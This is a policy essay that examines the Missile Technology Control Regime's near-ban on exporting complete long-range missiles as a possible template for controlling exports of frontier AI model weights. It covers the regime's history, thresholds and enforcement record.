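# The MTCR's near-ban on complete missiles as a template for controlling frontier AI model weights

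## What are the MTCR and model weights, and why compare them?

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement among 35 governments to coordinate their national export controls on missiles, drones and the equipment for making them. Category I covers the most capable complete missiles, their major subsystems and the plants that make them, and members have agreed to refuse nearly every application to export these items. Category II covers everything else the MTCR controls, mostly parts and materials with other uses, and members judge these exports case by case.

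Model weights are the numbers a developer gets from training an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Someone with the weights and suitable software and computers can reproduce the model's abilities.

American export controls on AI began with hardware. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how they covered advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from October 2022, then extended to the weights of the most advanced models in January 2025, under a rule that the next administration rescinded that May. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered one company, Anthropic, to get a licence before providing two named models to any foreign person. Neither the weights rule nor the Anthropic order lasted long in its original form. Governments that want a more durable way to control the weights of a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of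 its time) could look to the MTCR's near-ban on finished missiles.

### Lists, licences and review policies

A government that wants to restrict exports usually starts with a control list, which describes items by their technical specifications. A company needs a government licence to export any product that matches an entry. Some entries cover weapons, and others cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses dual-use exports and gives each entry a code. Analysts at CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, cite entry 4A004, which covers certain computers, including "neural computers".

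Listing an item only means that exporters must apply for permission to export it. Officials then decide under a review policy. They may approve applications unless they find a reason to refuse, review them case by case with no initial presumption, or presume denial unless the applicant shows why the sale deserves an exception. The MTCR Guidelines give some idea of what officials weigh in a case-by-case review: the recipient's missile and space programmes, how much the item would add to them, the credibility of the buyer's assurances about its use, and the risk that terrorists get hold of it.

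No list covers everything that might help a weapons programme, so governments add a catch-all, which controls unlisted items based on what the buyer intends to do with them. The American version dates from the early 1990s. According to the CSET analysts, an exporter needs a licence for any item, however ordinary, if the exporter knows that it will go into a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon or a missile. "Knows" includes being aware of a high probability, and exporters who deliberately avoid finding out are still covered. BIS can also tell a company that a particular transaction needs a licence. Lawyers call a written notice of this kind an is-informed letter, and the Commerce Department used one against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

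An export need not cross a border either. American law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export. This matters to AI developers because they employ many foreign nationals. Woodward and Rogoyski note that only a second letter, two weeks after the first, exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement on one of the two models.

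### A regime that is not a treaty

Refusing to sell a sensitive technology achieves little if the buyer can get it from another country. Governments of the supplying countries have therefore formed supplier regimes, in which they agree on a common list of controlled items and a common policy, and each applies them through its own law. The four active today are the Nuclear Suppliers Group for nuclear goods, the Australia Group for chemical and biological goods, the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use technology, and the MTCR for missiles.

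France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States began talks on missiles in 1983, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and other catastrophic threats. Canada and Japan joined later, and the seven launched the regime in April 1987. They were worried about missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and in 1992 the members widened the aim to include missiles for delivering chemical and biological weapons. Russia joined in 1995, and India, the newest member, in 2016. China has agreed to apply the guidelines but is not a member, and its application is under review. The regime's two documents are the Guidelines, which set out the common export policy, and the Annex, which lists the equipment, software and technology the policy covers.

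The MTCR's own answers to frequently asked questions describe it as "an informal political understanding" that is not legally binding and has no regime-wide system for checking compliance. It has no secretariat, and France circulates the paperwork. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new member. But each government decides alone on individual sales, and no member can veto another's exports, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*.

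The members do have a no-undercut policy. When one of them refuses an export and notifies the rest, the others agree to consult before they consider selling the same item. Since 2003, they have also required one another to keep catch-all controls. The Guidelines don't distinguish between sales to members and sales to outsiders, and members have said explicitly that joining does not entitle a country to another member's technology.

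An arrangement like the MTCR needs no ratification, which would suit a field that moves as fast as AI. The drawback is that each government's own licensing office determines how strictly the common policy is applied.

### What is in a weights file

Training begins with a network of adjustable numbers that produces nonsense. The developer runs huge amounts of text or other data through the network, measures the error in its predictions, and changes every number slightly to reduce that error. After many rounds, the numbers settle at useful values, which are the model's weights. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace-research institute, calls them "essentially the 'knowledge' of the model" in a 2026 paper on export controls and AI.

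*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contrasts model weights with ordinary programs: engineers can debug lines of code, whereas training sets hundreds of billions to trillions of weights that together determine a model's behaviour. Researchers can sometimes link features of the weights to particular inputs or outputs, but nobody can identify the part of the file that finds software vulnerabilities. A licensing officer therefore could not cut the sensitive part out of a weights file, as they could cut sensitive pages from a technical manual.

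A model's weights can fit on a portable hard drive. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is roughly another word for weights. At one byte each, they take up about 2.8 terabytes.

Running the model requires specialised AI chips and software as well as the weights. The operator loads the weights into the chips' memory, and the software turns the user's request into numbers and passes them through the network to predict the next fragment of text. It then adds that fragment to the request and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A model the size of Kimi K3 does not fit in the memory of any single chip, so its operator has to spread it across many linked ones. A recipient of stolen or purchased weights would still need that hardware, but would skip the training, which takes most of the money and expertise.

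Most customers of a frontier developer have remote access to a model and never receive its weights. They send requests through an app or a programming interface, and the model runs on servers that the developer controls. The developer can log what people ask, refuse some requests and close accounts. In June 2026 Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. It could not have switched off copies on somebody else's servers. Whoever holds the weights can run them unobserved, copy them and retrain them, and an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes the common guardrails on AI systems as easy and cheap to remove.

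Remote access still carries risks. A contributor to Just Security, a law and national-security site, observes that a foreign adversary may not need the weights, because a user in a restricted country could ask an American model for missile-guidance code. Before June 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, foreign remote access to American software services did not generally count as an export. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that the weights stay in the United States while companies sell their capabilities around the world through the cloud, and that regulators struggle to say which part of this is the export. A rule modelled on the MTCR would apply most naturally to the weights, because one party can hand them to another.

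Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models include Kimi K3, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen series, and anyone with enough computing power can run them without the developer's involvement. Closed weights stay with the developer, who sells access to the model. The difference matters for export control because control lists generally exempt software and information that are already public. The American control-list entry of January 2025, ECCN 4E091, applied only to closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie.

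### Part by part, or as a whole

Governments that try to fit AI into their existing control lists mostly do so piece by piece. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on military uses of AI, defends this approach by arguing that an AI system consists of familiar subsystems, many of which existing controls already cover. It recommends that any new control focus on training data.

Under the piecemeal method Brockmann describes, an exporter assesses the algorithm, the training data and the finished model separately. The exporter asks whether each is software "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using a listed item, or technology "required" for that item to reach its controlled performance. Basic learning algorithms nearly always escape control because they have so many uses. A model trained on one arms maker's own data for one weapon may well be controlled. A general-purpose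 model is harder to classify because it might help with many controlled items without being designed for any of them. Brockmann does not think licensing officers can solve this problem by applying controls more broadly, because controlling every transfer of widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

The MTCR's members control missile parts, but they treat complete missiles as a separate class and presume they will refuse an export whatever the buyer's purpose. A trained frontier model is somewhat similar to a complete missile, because someone else has already paid for the computing, gathered the data and done the training, and the recipient gets a working product. This resemblance raises the question of whether governments should normally refuse exports of frontier weights, as they do for long-range missiles.

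### Who has drawn the comparison

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to put model weights under a Category I rule. The template is an interpretation of the MTCR's own text. The missile comparison appears mainly in commentary on the events of June 2026, where writers use it loosely. Telecom Live's *US just treated an AI model like a missile* makes it most bluntly, but the article also groups AI models with chips, lithography machines, cryptography hardware and missile guidance systems. Its point is that export law had assumed dangerous technology to be a physical object. That is overstated. Hoefer, writing for Tech Policy Press the same month, points out that American controls have long covered software and electronic transmissions of technical data. Hoefer says the new step was applying them to a service that anyone can call at any time.

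Others mention missiles to reject the parallel. Cody, in a July 2026 article for Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that software does not behave like "a centrifuge or a ballistic missile" and that a trained model is a file which can travel in seconds. A 2.8-terabyte model would take about forty minutes over a ten-gigabit line, but the contrast with missiles still holds. The 2024 Bulletin article names the MTCR as one of the things that make a nuclear arsenal hard to acquire, then says that very little can stop the spread of an AI model once its developer has released it openly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closest to treating the regime as a precedent, in a footnote that lists it among analogous agreements, but its export-control proposals concern chips.

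Most people who use a weapons analogy for AI choose nuclear energy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* traces the comparison to Bill Gates in 2019 and later to Sam Altman and others at OpenAI, who suggested an international agency on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The article objects that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the nuclear comparison makes people too optimistic about controlling its spread, an objection that would also apply to a comparison with missiles.

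Writers who know the history of software controls tend to start by comparing model weights to encryption. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that published weights are more like encryption than centrifuges, and proposes controlling the hardware instead. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States classified strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s but had largely given up controlling it by 2000, after the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source code.

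According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the closest precedent for multilateral control of a category of software is the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 decision to add "intrusion software", meaning tools for breaking into computers, to its control list. Cody recounts that the definitions also covered legitimate penetration testing, in which specialists attack a client's systems to find weak points, and that the US Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule to implement the decision after security researchers and industry objected.

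## What does Category I forbid, and why were complete missiles singled out?

The MTCR's members had an easier task than the drafters of the Wassenaar entry on intrusion software, because they could define a dangerous missile by how much it can carry and how far. Category I covers any rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, whether the buyer wants to launch warheads, scientific instruments or satellites.

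### Complete systems and major subsystems

The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) sorts controlled goods into 17 numbered items. Items 1 and 2 make up Category I and take up six of the Annex's 82 pages. The other fifteen are Category II and range from rocket fuels to ball bearings.

Item 1 covers complete delivery systems. These are rockets, including ballistic missiles, space launch vehicles and sounding rockets (which carry instruments into the upper atmosphere), and unmanned aircraft, including cruise missiles, reconnaissance drones and target drones. The item also covers production facilities specially designed for these systems, the software that runs those facilities, and software that coordinates more than one of a missile's subsystems. The last entry covers "technology", meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. This can be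 technical data, such as blueprints, formulae and algorithms, or technical assistance, such as training and consulting. An engineer who coaches a foreign team in assembling a long-range rocket may therefore need a licence even if no hardware leaves the country.

Item 2 covers the major subsystems of such a missile: rocket stages, re-entry vehicles (the shells that protect warheads as they return through the atmosphere), large rocket motors and engines, guidance sets, the mechanisms that steer a rocket by deflecting its exhaust, and the devices that arm and detonate a warhead. Some of these have their own thresholds. A rocket motor counts if its total impulse, which is thrust multiplied by burning time, reaches 1.1 million newton-seconds, equivalent to 110,000 newtons for ten seconds. A guidance set counts if its error is no more than 3.33% of the range, so that half the payloads aimed at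 a target 300 km away land within 10 km of it. Governments may treat several of these subsystems as Category II if the maker designed them for a less worrying use, such as a manned aircraft or a re-entry vehicle that carries no weapon. The buyer must then sign an end-use statement, and the quantity must fit the stated use.

A rule that covered only assembled missiles would be easy to evade. According to the US government's *MTCR Annex Handbook* (2017), manufacturers usually ship a rocket's stages in separate crates and assemble them near the launch site.

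A seller also cannot avoid these controls by building a controlled item into a larger product. Under the MTCR Guidelines, a system that contains a Category I item becomes Category I itself, unless the item cannot be separated, removed or duplicated. A small research rocket with a Category I guidance set would be treated like a ballistic missile, because the buyer could remove the guidance set and use it in something bigger.

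### Factories, missiles and parts

Members are strictest about Category I production facilities. Under the MTCR Guidelines, they will not authorise any transfer of these facilities until further notice, with no exceptions.

The term "production facilities" is narrow, though, and covers only specially designed equipment and software integrated into an installation for developing or producing a controlled system. The MTCR Annex treats equipment as "specially designed" only if it has no other use, so a general-purpose machine tool would not qualify just because it stood in a missile plant. Bowen (1997) recounts in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* that the original guidelines left the term undefined, and that members found inconsistencies when they compared their national control lists. Ten years after the regime began, Bowen still described the concept as a problem.

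The absolute bar does not cover knowledge of how to build a missile. Members have agreed to scrutinize design and production technology as closely as the related equipment, as far as their national laws allow. They therefore apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of the drawings for a Category I rocket motor, but flatly refuse to export the plant for making it. This is a little odd, because a buyer with good drawings and a few experienced engineers could get much of the way to building its own plant.

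The strong presumption of denial covers everything else in Category I, including complete missiles, "regardless of their purpose". Members may still approve an export, but only "on rare occasions" and on two conditions. The exporting government must get binding undertakings from the recipient's government, and it must take responsibility for every step needed to keep the item to its stated use. A buyer's signature does not satisfy the second condition. Tom Karako of CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* that the exporting government, not the recipient, is responsible for checking the end use.

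The undertakings cover copying as well as use. The recipient promises to use the item only for the purpose it has stated, and not to modify or replicate it without the exporter's consent. It also promises not to pass on the item, any replica of it or anything derived from it without consent. Members ask for the same assurances for Category II exports that could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, but for Category I the promises must be binding and made between governments.

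Even so, the Guidelines leave it to the exporting government's "sole and sovereign judgement" whether an occasion is rare enough.

Category II exports are reviewed case by case, and most are approved. In fiscal year 2005, according to the Department of Commerce's *Missile Technology Controls* (2006), the department approved 793 applications to export missile-controlled goods, worth $2.1 billion, denied five, worth $649,000, and returned 31 without action. These figures cover dual-use goods and some manufacturing equipment, not sales of complete missiles. They also make the controls look looser than they were, because exporters rarely apply for a licence they expect to be refused, and most of the goods were going to countries of no missile concern. The department was much more suspicious of exports that needed a licence only because of the buyer or the intended use, denying 35 of those applications,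 approving 101 and returning 176.

The Guidelines contain another strong presumption of denial, which depends on the buyer's intent. It applies when a government judges from persuasive information that an item is meant for delivering weapons of mass destruction, even if the item is a Category II part or a missile too small to appear in the Annex. Ozga (1994) explains that when the members widened the regime's purpose from nuclear weapons to include chemical and biological ones, they had to deal with warheads that fit on rockets well below the thresholds of 500 kg payload and 300 km range. Lowering the thresholds would have brought a great many ordinary battlefield weapons into Category I, so the members kept them and added a test of intent.

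Officials judging a buyer's intent need evidence that the buyer has good reason to hide. The Category I presumption of denial applies to any complete long-range missile, so officials can apply it without knowing what the buyer intends.

### Trading range against payload

Category I's payload and range thresholds have to be considered together, because a rocket flies farther when it carries less. A rocket advertised with a payload of 700 kg and a range of 250 km falls short of Category I on those figures. But if the operator loads only 500 kg, the lighter rocket is moving faster when its propellant runs out, so it flies farther and may fall within Category I.

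Two textbook formulas give a rough idea of the gain. A rocket's speed at burnout is v = u × ln(M/m), where u is the speed of the exhaust, M is the rocket's mass at launch and m is its mass after the propellant has gone. Its greatest range over flat ground is about v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Suppose our rocket weighs 800 kg empty, holds 1,465 kg of propellant and has an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second:

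- With 700 kg aboard, M is 2,965 kg and m is 1,500 kg. The burnout speed is about 1,567 metres per second, and the range is 250 km.
- With 500 kg aboard, M is 2,765 kg and m is 1,300 kg. The burnout speed rises to about 1,736 metres per second, and the range to 307 km.

So the rocket belongs in Category I. (The formulas ignore air resistance and the pull of gravity during the burn. A real rocket would need more propellant to reach these distances, but it would still gain range from a lighter load.)

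The answer depends on the design. A rocket that weighed 1,200 kg empty and held 1,855 kg of propellant would match the same brochure but fly only about 293 km with a 500 kg payload. A licensing officer could not tell these two rockets apart without engineering data. The rule about systems that contain a Category I item, read literally, might still cover the heavier one. Its motor delivers about 4.3 million newton-seconds, nearly four times the threshold in Item 2, so the rule's application would depend only on whether the motor was usable in a Category I missile and whether anyone could separate or copy it.

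The MTCR Annex tells governments to take account of the trade-off between range and payload when they review exports of complete systems, and its definitions are written to stop sellers from understating either figure. Range means the maximum distance the design allows, with full tanks and on the trajectory that carries the rocket farthest. Officials disregard operational restrictions and the limits of telemetry and data links, so a drone with fuel for 400 km has a range of 400 km even if its radio link fails at 150 km. Officials also measure a drone's range one way, so a maker cannot halve the figure to allow for the return flight. Payload is everything the vehicle can carry or deliver that does not keep it in flight. On a ballistic missile whose re-entry vehicle separates, payload includes the re-entry vehicle, its guidance equipment and decoys, as well as the explosive.

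The same approach covers some civilian rockets. The MTCR handbook gives the example of a launcher specified by its maker to put satellites of less than 500 kg into orbit. Reaching orbit takes far more speed than reaching a target 300 km away, so the launcher might well carry more than 500 kg that far.

Analysts outside government can also run the test, within limits. Nautilus Institute's *Ballistics Missile Defense* examines whether the United States could transfer a ship-based interceptor, a defensive missile that carries a small "kill vehicle" to destroy incoming warheads. It replaces the kill vehicle with a 500 kg payload and recalculates the range. Some of the interceptor's parameters were not public, so the analysts had to guess them.

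Governments have disagreed over such calculations. China developed the M-11 missile for export with a stated range of 280 km. Bowen reports that the United States counted it as Category I, arguing that with a smaller warhead it could still carry more than 500 kg past 300 km. China's leaders disagreed. The same trade-off probably explains why sources differ on the Soviet Scud. Bowen gives the Scud-B a range of 280 km, while CSIS calls the Scud the only ballistic missile above the MTCR threshold that was widespread in 1987. Both can be right if a Scud flies farther with a lighter warhead.

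### What Category I leaves out

The near-ban covers a complete missile only if it can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Rockets and drones that can fly at least 300 km, but not with a 500 kg payload, fall under Item 19 in Category II. A rocket that can carry 200 kg over 350 km is one example, unless it could carry 500 kg over 300 km with a different load of fuel. Members review exports of these systems case by case. The plants that make them are also in Category II, so the ban on exporting factories does not apply to them. Item 20 similarly puts smaller rocket stages and motors in Category II.

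Manned aircraft are outside the regime, although a bomber can carry a nuclear weapon farther than many missiles. To close one gap, the members made software for converting a manned aircraft into a drone Category I if the drone meets the Item 1 thresholds.

The MTCR Annex also exempts technology "in the public domain", meaning technology released without restrictions on sharing it further. Copyright does not count as a restriction. Basic scientific research is exempt too, provided its main aim is new knowledge and not a practical product. The public-domain exemption applies regardless of danger, so a published design for a missile component would not be controlled as technology, however useful it was to a weapons programme. The Annex does not specify who may publish, so each government decides under its own laws whether putting a controlled design on the internet is an export.

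The Annex exempts software that is in the public domain, as well as software that shops sell from stock to anyone and that customers can install without much help from the supplier. A note limits this exemption to general-purpose, mass-market software. On its face, posting specialised missile software online therefore does not exempt it from control, though a published paper describing the same methods might be exempt.

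Once a member has approved the export of an item, the buyer may also receive the minimum technology and software (but not source code) needed to install, operate, maintain and repair it. Bug fixes are allowed only if they do not otherwise improve the item's performance, so a supplier cannot sell a modest guidance system and later upgrade it with a patch.

### Backing up a refusal

The MTCR Guidelines commit members to exchanging information, but they don't bar members from undercutting one another's export refusals. Members promised that separately, because refusing a licence can hand the sale to a competitor in another member state. The company that lost the sale will be furious, and its government will be slower to refuse the next licence.

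Sources differ on how strong the promise is. CSIS writes that all partners agree to deny an export if any one of them has denied it, and the Department of Commerce describes a commitment to "honor" other members' denials. The MTCR itself describes a weaker duty to consult first. This account is probably safer to rely on because it is consistent with the Guidelines' wording on sovereign judgement.

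The regime gives members no way to penalise one another. The United States wrote penalties into its own law in November 1990, after companies in several member states had supplied a missile project in Argentina. According to Bowen, Congress required the government to automatically sanction American or foreign companies that took part in trade the MTCR prohibits. The George H. W. Bush administration opposed the law because it wanted to weigh missile sales against its other interests. Congress made one large concession, which was that the president could not impose sanctions if another MTCR member had authorised the export, unless the exporter had obtained the approval by fraud or misrepresentation. The law therefore helps enforce members' refusals to authorise exports.

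The sanctions can cut a foreign company off from American exports, from selling to the United States and from government contracts. By 2006 the United States had imposed them on entities in eleven countries, according to the Department of Commerce. Three of those countries (India, Russia and South Africa) are now members of the regime. Israel agreed to follow the guidelines when the United States threatened to sanction Israeli firms for transferring missile technology to South Africa. The United States sanctioned Armscor, the South African arms company that had received rocket technology from Israel, for two years.

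### Where the two numbers came from

American officials had worried about the spread of missiles since at least the 1960s. In November 1982 President Reagan signed a directive, *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy*, which replaced 1964 guidance on transfers of strategic missile hardware and technology. According to Bowen, it required agencies to restrain the spread of nuclear-capable ballistic and cruise missiles, control civilian rocket technology just as tightly, and bring in the other supplier countries. Reagan allowed exceptions for friends and allies, but CSIS reports that each one needed the president's special approval and a promise not to pass the technology on.

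The directive concerned missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons", and someone had to determine which missiles met that description. Richard Speier had joined the Pentagon that year to start its Office of Non-Proliferation Policy, and he worked on the MTCR for the next decade. *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier 1995) is his insider's history of the negotiations. Vann Van Diepen, who led American work on the regime from 1991 to 2006, cautions in a foreword that the account reflects Speier's own perspective, including a dislike of the State Department. That bias should matter less for the origin of the numbers, which came from Speier's own department.

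In the passage that CSIS reprints, Speier describes a Pentagon working group that met on 3 June 1983. It settled provisionally on three measurements:

- The payload was 500 kg. A staff member in the nuclear nonproliferation group at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a country of concern was likely to develop in the medium term would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg.
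- The range was 300 km. The group looked at the Korean peninsula, the most compact region where it expected nuclear-capable missiles to spread. Military planners there would want to keep their launchers well back from the border and still hit targets deep on the other side.
- The accuracy was 10 km, meaning that half the missiles would land within 10 km of the target. With a larger error than that, a 20-kiloton bomb aimed at a spread-out city would do significantly less damage.

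The accuracy figure dropped out of the definition of a complete missile but survives in Item 2's threshold for guidance sets.

Bowen ties the 300 km figure to the Middle East, where the United States was worried about both missiles and nuclear programmes. The Korean explanation is more convincing because Speier, who was in the Pentagon at the time, describes how the group derived the number. The Middle East may still have helped American negotiators persuade their allies to accept the figure.

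These were rough estimates. One laboratory employee supplied a range of weights, and the working group chose a figure near the bottom of it. But the group did start from a particular harm, a nuclear attack on a city, and work back to the machine that could cause it. The resulting threshold has lasted about four decades. In New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, however, Christopher Ford defends a later American change to the rules on drones and calls the threshold a "1980s-era" benchmark that has not fared well.

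### Why complete missiles?

The working group wanted to make nuclear-capable missiles difficult to acquire. It proposed a ban on exporting complete missiles, complete plants for making them, and possibly major subsystems. As Speier puts it, a country that wanted a missile would then have to assemble one out of "smaller bits and pieces", which is hard. Buying the parts does not give a country engineers who have learned from failed test flights how to make those parts work together.

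Some countries were already trying to buy missile technology in parts. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned in its 1980 annual report that buyers could get American missile components one by one through normal commercial licensing, ostensibly for civilian purposes. Bowen describes Category II as the answer to this, meant to hinder countries that could not get complete systems, plants or major subsystems from abroad. The near-ban in Category I was therefore meant to work together with Category II's case-by-case reviews, because by itself it would have pushed determined buyers towards the parts market.

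The founders also had to decide whether to treat missiles like fighter aircraft, which governments sold fairly freely to countries they trusted, or like nuclear weapons, whose spread they treated as a danger in itself. CSIS traces how American officials came to group missiles with nuclear weapons. In arms-transfer talks with the Soviet Union in 1978 and 1979, the disarmament agency suggested putting ballistic missiles at the top of a list of "weapons of ill repute" to be restricted worldwide, but nothing came of it. However, South Korea, Taiwan and Libya all carried out conspicuous missile tests between 1978 and 1980, Iraq tried to buy rocket stages from Italy in 1979, and India launched a satellite in 1980, six years after its first nuclear test. Because several countries were developing missiles and nuclear technology side by side, a missile programme looked like a sign that a bomb might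 follow.

According to Bowen, officials announcing the regime in 1987 gave two reasons for treating aircraft differently from missiles. Missiles offered "speed and surprise" that manned aircraft could not match. Comparable controls were also not feasible for the aircraft market, which had existed for decades and was worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

The military argument on its own would not justify leaving aircraft out, since they can also deliver nuclear weapons, only more slowly. The commercial argument seems to have mattered at least as much. Long-range missiles had few legitimate buyers, and the countries trying to build their own depended on technology from a small number of industrialised states. Seven governments could agree on a near-ban because it would cost their companies relatively little and because they controlled much of what the buyers needed. The Soviet Union was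 the large exception, as it was selling complete missiles and was not part of the agreement. A government that wanted to copy Category I for model weights would have to ask whether the market for weights was more like the market for missiles in 1987 or the market for aircraft.

Space rockets were the hardest case because they did have legitimate buyers. The Guidelines state that the regime is not meant to impede national space programmes, provided that those programmes could not contribute to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. That condition removes most of the assurance, because a space launcher can serve as a ballistic missile once it has a weapon on top and different guidance software. The United States took about eighteen months to persuade its partners fully that controls on missiles would not work without controls on launchers. The partners had reason to hesitate, because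 the controls could harm relations with developing countries and disrupt joint space projects with countries outside the regime. According to CSIS, the members also protected cooperation that existing treaties already covered, including American supplies of Polaris and Trident missiles to Britain.

Karako believes the nuclear comparison was useful during the Cold War but now does harm, because precise conventional missiles have become ordinary weapons that American allies need. The State Department moved partway towards this view in September 2025, when it began to review certain drones as if they were fighter aircraft.

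Factories got the harshest rule because a country that buys a missile plant can make as many missiles as it likes and sell them to buyers the original exporter would have refused. A country that buys only finished missiles has a fixed number and may need the seller for spare parts. American governments have held to the rule on factories longer than to the others. In January 2025 President Biden told agencies to be more flexible about exporting some Category I systems to partners with strong export controls. His memorandum still ruled out exporting complete production facilities, which Crowell & Moring's *Biden Administration Updates Policy Guidance* (2025) describes as those with every capability needed to produce a Category I system independently.

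## Has the near-ban on complete missiles worked?

The MTCR's founders had trouble enforcing their rules almost as soon as they announced them. In the winter of 1987–88, it emerged that West European companies, including some from member countries, were helping Argentina build the Condor II, a rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 km. Argentina said the rocket was for launching satellites. According to Bowen, American intelligence had concluded by July 1988 that the real goal was to supply Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each. The members made the project a priority at their first policy meeting that September. *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) dates the end of the joint project to 1990. *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) reported that Argentina had handed over the last "missing" parts.

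*Official Notes Success of 1987 Missile Control Regime* (Gomez, 1992) quotes an American official who called the Condor II's collapse "directly attributable" to the MTCR. The official had an obvious interest in saying so, and later accounts give the regime only part of the credit. FAS, a group of American scientists that works on arms control, lists two causes: Egypt and Iraq withdrew their support, and the European countries whose firms had supplied the technology joined the regime. NTI adds that the United States transferred computer and nuclear technology to Argentina in exchange for ending the programme. So the controls probably did hurt the Condor II, but the project had also lost its customers, and Argentina received American technology for ending it.

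### How much credit does the regime deserve?

Brazil and South Africa followed a similar course. Brazil ended two missile programmes in the early 1990s. Karp's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* reports that it joined the MTCR in 1995, after winning access to American technical help with its space launcher. South Africa gave up its ballistic missile and a closely related space launcher in 1994. The United States had made ending the launcher programme a condition of supporting South Africa's membership, so American diplomats could use the MTCR to offer benefits as well as to refuse them.

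Spector also lists Taiwan, Libya and several East European countries among the successes. His inclusion of China's 1992 decision not to send M-11 missiles to Pakistan looks doubtful, because Karp writes that China supplied M-11s to Pakistan in 1992 and 1993.

Both writers attribute much of the decline in missile programs to other events. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1990s, and a government that has renounced nuclear weapons finds it easier to give up the missiles that would have carried them. The Soviet Union collapsed, governments changed, and wars between states became rarer. Spector argues that the regime helped diplomats use these opportunities because it had already established that long-range missiles should be eliminated.

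Several of the countries that gave up missiles carried on developing space launchers, which need much the same technology. Karp reasonably takes this as evidence that they didn't give up missiles simply because rockets were too difficult. Karp estimates that about a dozen countries were considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s, and counts four in 2012: Iran, North Korea, India and possibly Pakistan.

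Scholars disagree about how long the effect lasts. Bowen (1997) held that the regime had "slowed dramatically" the spread of missiles by making them more expensive and politically harder to develop. Mistry's *Beyond the MTCR* (2003) maintains that the regime may temporarily weaken a government's determination to build a missile but cannot prevent it from eventually developing one. Neither estimates how much the regime itself contributed, which would be hard to do because the controls, the end of the Cold War and the American inducements all arrived within a few years of one another.

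A 1995 American intelligence forecast offers a rough check. Analysts predicted that for the next 15 years no country beyond the major declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten the 48 contiguous states, partly because they expected the MTCR to remain a "substantial barrier". A panel led by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, objected that this relied too heavily on a voluntary arrangement, but the forecast held. In 2012 Karp described North Korea's long-range tests as unsuccessful. By 2018, according to Spector, North Korea had demonstrated a missile that could reach at least the western United States. This is what we would expect if Mistry is right. The delay was still valuable, even if the MTCR was responsible for only some of it.

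### North Korea, Iran and China

The founders left one large gap on purpose. About a dozen countries already had Soviet Scud missiles in 1987, and Karp reports that the negotiators had given up on stopping Scuds from spreading further before they announced the regime. Scud technology then became the hardest problem in missile control.

North Korea is the clearest case. Analysts long believed that it acquired Scuds through Egypt around 1980 and used them to develop the larger Nodong, versions of which it supplied to Iran and Pakistan. Later evidence suggested that it had also relied on Russian missiles and technology for much longer than they had thought. Russia has been an MTCR member since 1995, and Karp concludes that either its compliance was dubious or its law enforcement was "comical". North Korean missile exports did fall sharply after the early 1990s, but Joshua Pollack, an analyst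 whom Karp cites, thinks this was mainly because fewer countries wanted to buy them.

Iran shows how a determined buyer gets around controls on parts. American diplomatic cables alleged that graphite vanes, which steer a rocket from inside its exhaust, were still reaching Iran from China through North Korea in 2010. Uzi Rubin, another analyst whom Karp cites, argues that Iran's own industry was by then too advanced for export controls to stop. On this view, imports sped up Iran's programme but did not determine whether it succeeded.

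China sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of 2,700 km. The deal became public in March 1988, less than a year after the regime began. China pledged to halt missile exports in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000, but Spector quotes two former American officials who found that Chinese firms kept transferring missile technology to Iran, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria. In 2002 China published a control list close to the MTCR's own, but the United States was still sanctioning Chinese firms in 2017. American officials tend to blame weak enforcement for the transfers, rather than deliberate policy. The George W. Bush administration blocked China's membership in 2004, partly out of distrust over the sales to Pakistan. Karp considers this a lost opportunity to bring in a major power.

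Spector defends the regime by arguing that its failures are few. The worst setbacks came in Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and India, none of which belonged to the MTCR at the time. In 2018, Spector counted ten states with both weapons of mass destruction and powerful missiles: the nine nuclear powers and Syria. The great majority of countries had neither. The MTCR could not stop the North Korean and Iranian programmes, but the UN Security Council used the MTCR Annex to define which missile goods were embargoed for both countries.

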